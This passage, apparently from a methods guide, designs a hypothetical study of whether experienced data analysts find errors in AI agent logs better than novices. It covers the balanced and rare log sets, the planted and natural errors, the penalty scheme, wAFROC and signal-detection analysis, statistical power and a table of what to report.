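A study could examine whether professional data analysts detect errors in agent logs better than novices do. It could include 20 analysts with at least three years of paid experience and 20 novices who have taken an introductory course but never done the job. Everyone would have to pass a short test of basic knowledge. Each analyst would be paired with a novice who reads the same logs in the same order.

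| | Balanced set | Rare set |
|---|---|---|
| Logs per reviewer | 40 | 40 |
| Flawed logs | 20 | 4 |
| Clean logs, half with surprising content | 20 | 36 |
| Penalty for accepting a flawed log | 1 point | 9 points |
| Penalty for not accepting a clean log | 1 point | 1 point |
| Best c | 0 | 0 |
| Main purpose | Measure ability | Measure caution |

The 20 flawed logs in the balanced set contain 30 errors. Ten logs have one planted error each, and the other ten have 20 natural errors in total. For the rare set, the researchers prepare another 20 flawed logs and divide them into five batches of four, each with two planted and two natural cases. They assign flawed logs to the two sets at random. Four analysts and their partners receive each batch, so each reviewer sees only four flawed logs in the rare set, but the results draw on all 20. The study needs 96 different logs in total.

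Reviewers learn the error rate before each set, and half of each group starts with the rare set. They have up to 12 minutes per log and can use the agent's files and the web, but not an AI. They must reach the end of a log before submitting it, so that nobody stops at the first error. Reviewers start each set with 40 bonus points, and a point is worth the same percentage of hourly pay for everyone. In the rare set, accepting everything or rejecting everything would lose a reviewer 36 points, so neither is a good shortcut. Nobody sees any results until the end.

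The primary measure is the difference between the groups' average wAFROC areas in the balanced set, which the researchers analyse with Obuchowski and Rockette's method for separate groups of readers. Before anyone reads a log, the researchers finalise the answer key, the severity weights and the rules for matching flags to errors. If a flag matches nothing in the key, experts judge it without knowing who raised it.

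If scores vary as much as in the previous section's example, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 in the area. wAFROC areas may vary more, so the researchers should recalculate this chance after the pilot. In the rare set, each group makes 80 judgements of flawed logs, which gives its hit rate to within about 11 percentage points at best. That's precise enough to detect a large shift in a group's caution, but not to assess one person.

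The whole study could take 16 hours per reviewer, or 640 hours in total. A team that doesn't have that much time should drop the rare set before it cuts the number of reviewers. If it drops the rare set, it should not make claims about how cautious people are at work.

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| wAFROC area | Each group's average, and the difference with a 95% interval |
| AUC | From the ratings of whole logs in the balanced set |
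| Hit and false alarm rates | For each group and set, with the numbers behind them |
| d′ and c | For each group and set, from a model that allows for differences between reviewers and logs |
| Errors found | Planted, natural and omitted items separately, with the results for each error |
| False marks per log | Ordinary and surprising clean logs separately, with doubtful flags counted both ways |
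| Actions | How often reviewers accepted, corrected, rejected or passed on flawed and clean logs, and how many corrections were right |
| "Cannot tell" answers | How many, and on which logs |
| Time | Minutes per log, for flawed and clean logs |
| Conditions | Stated error rates, penalties, pay, time limit and tools |
| Exclusions | Reviewers, logs and errors left out, with the reason and whether the decision came before or after the results |
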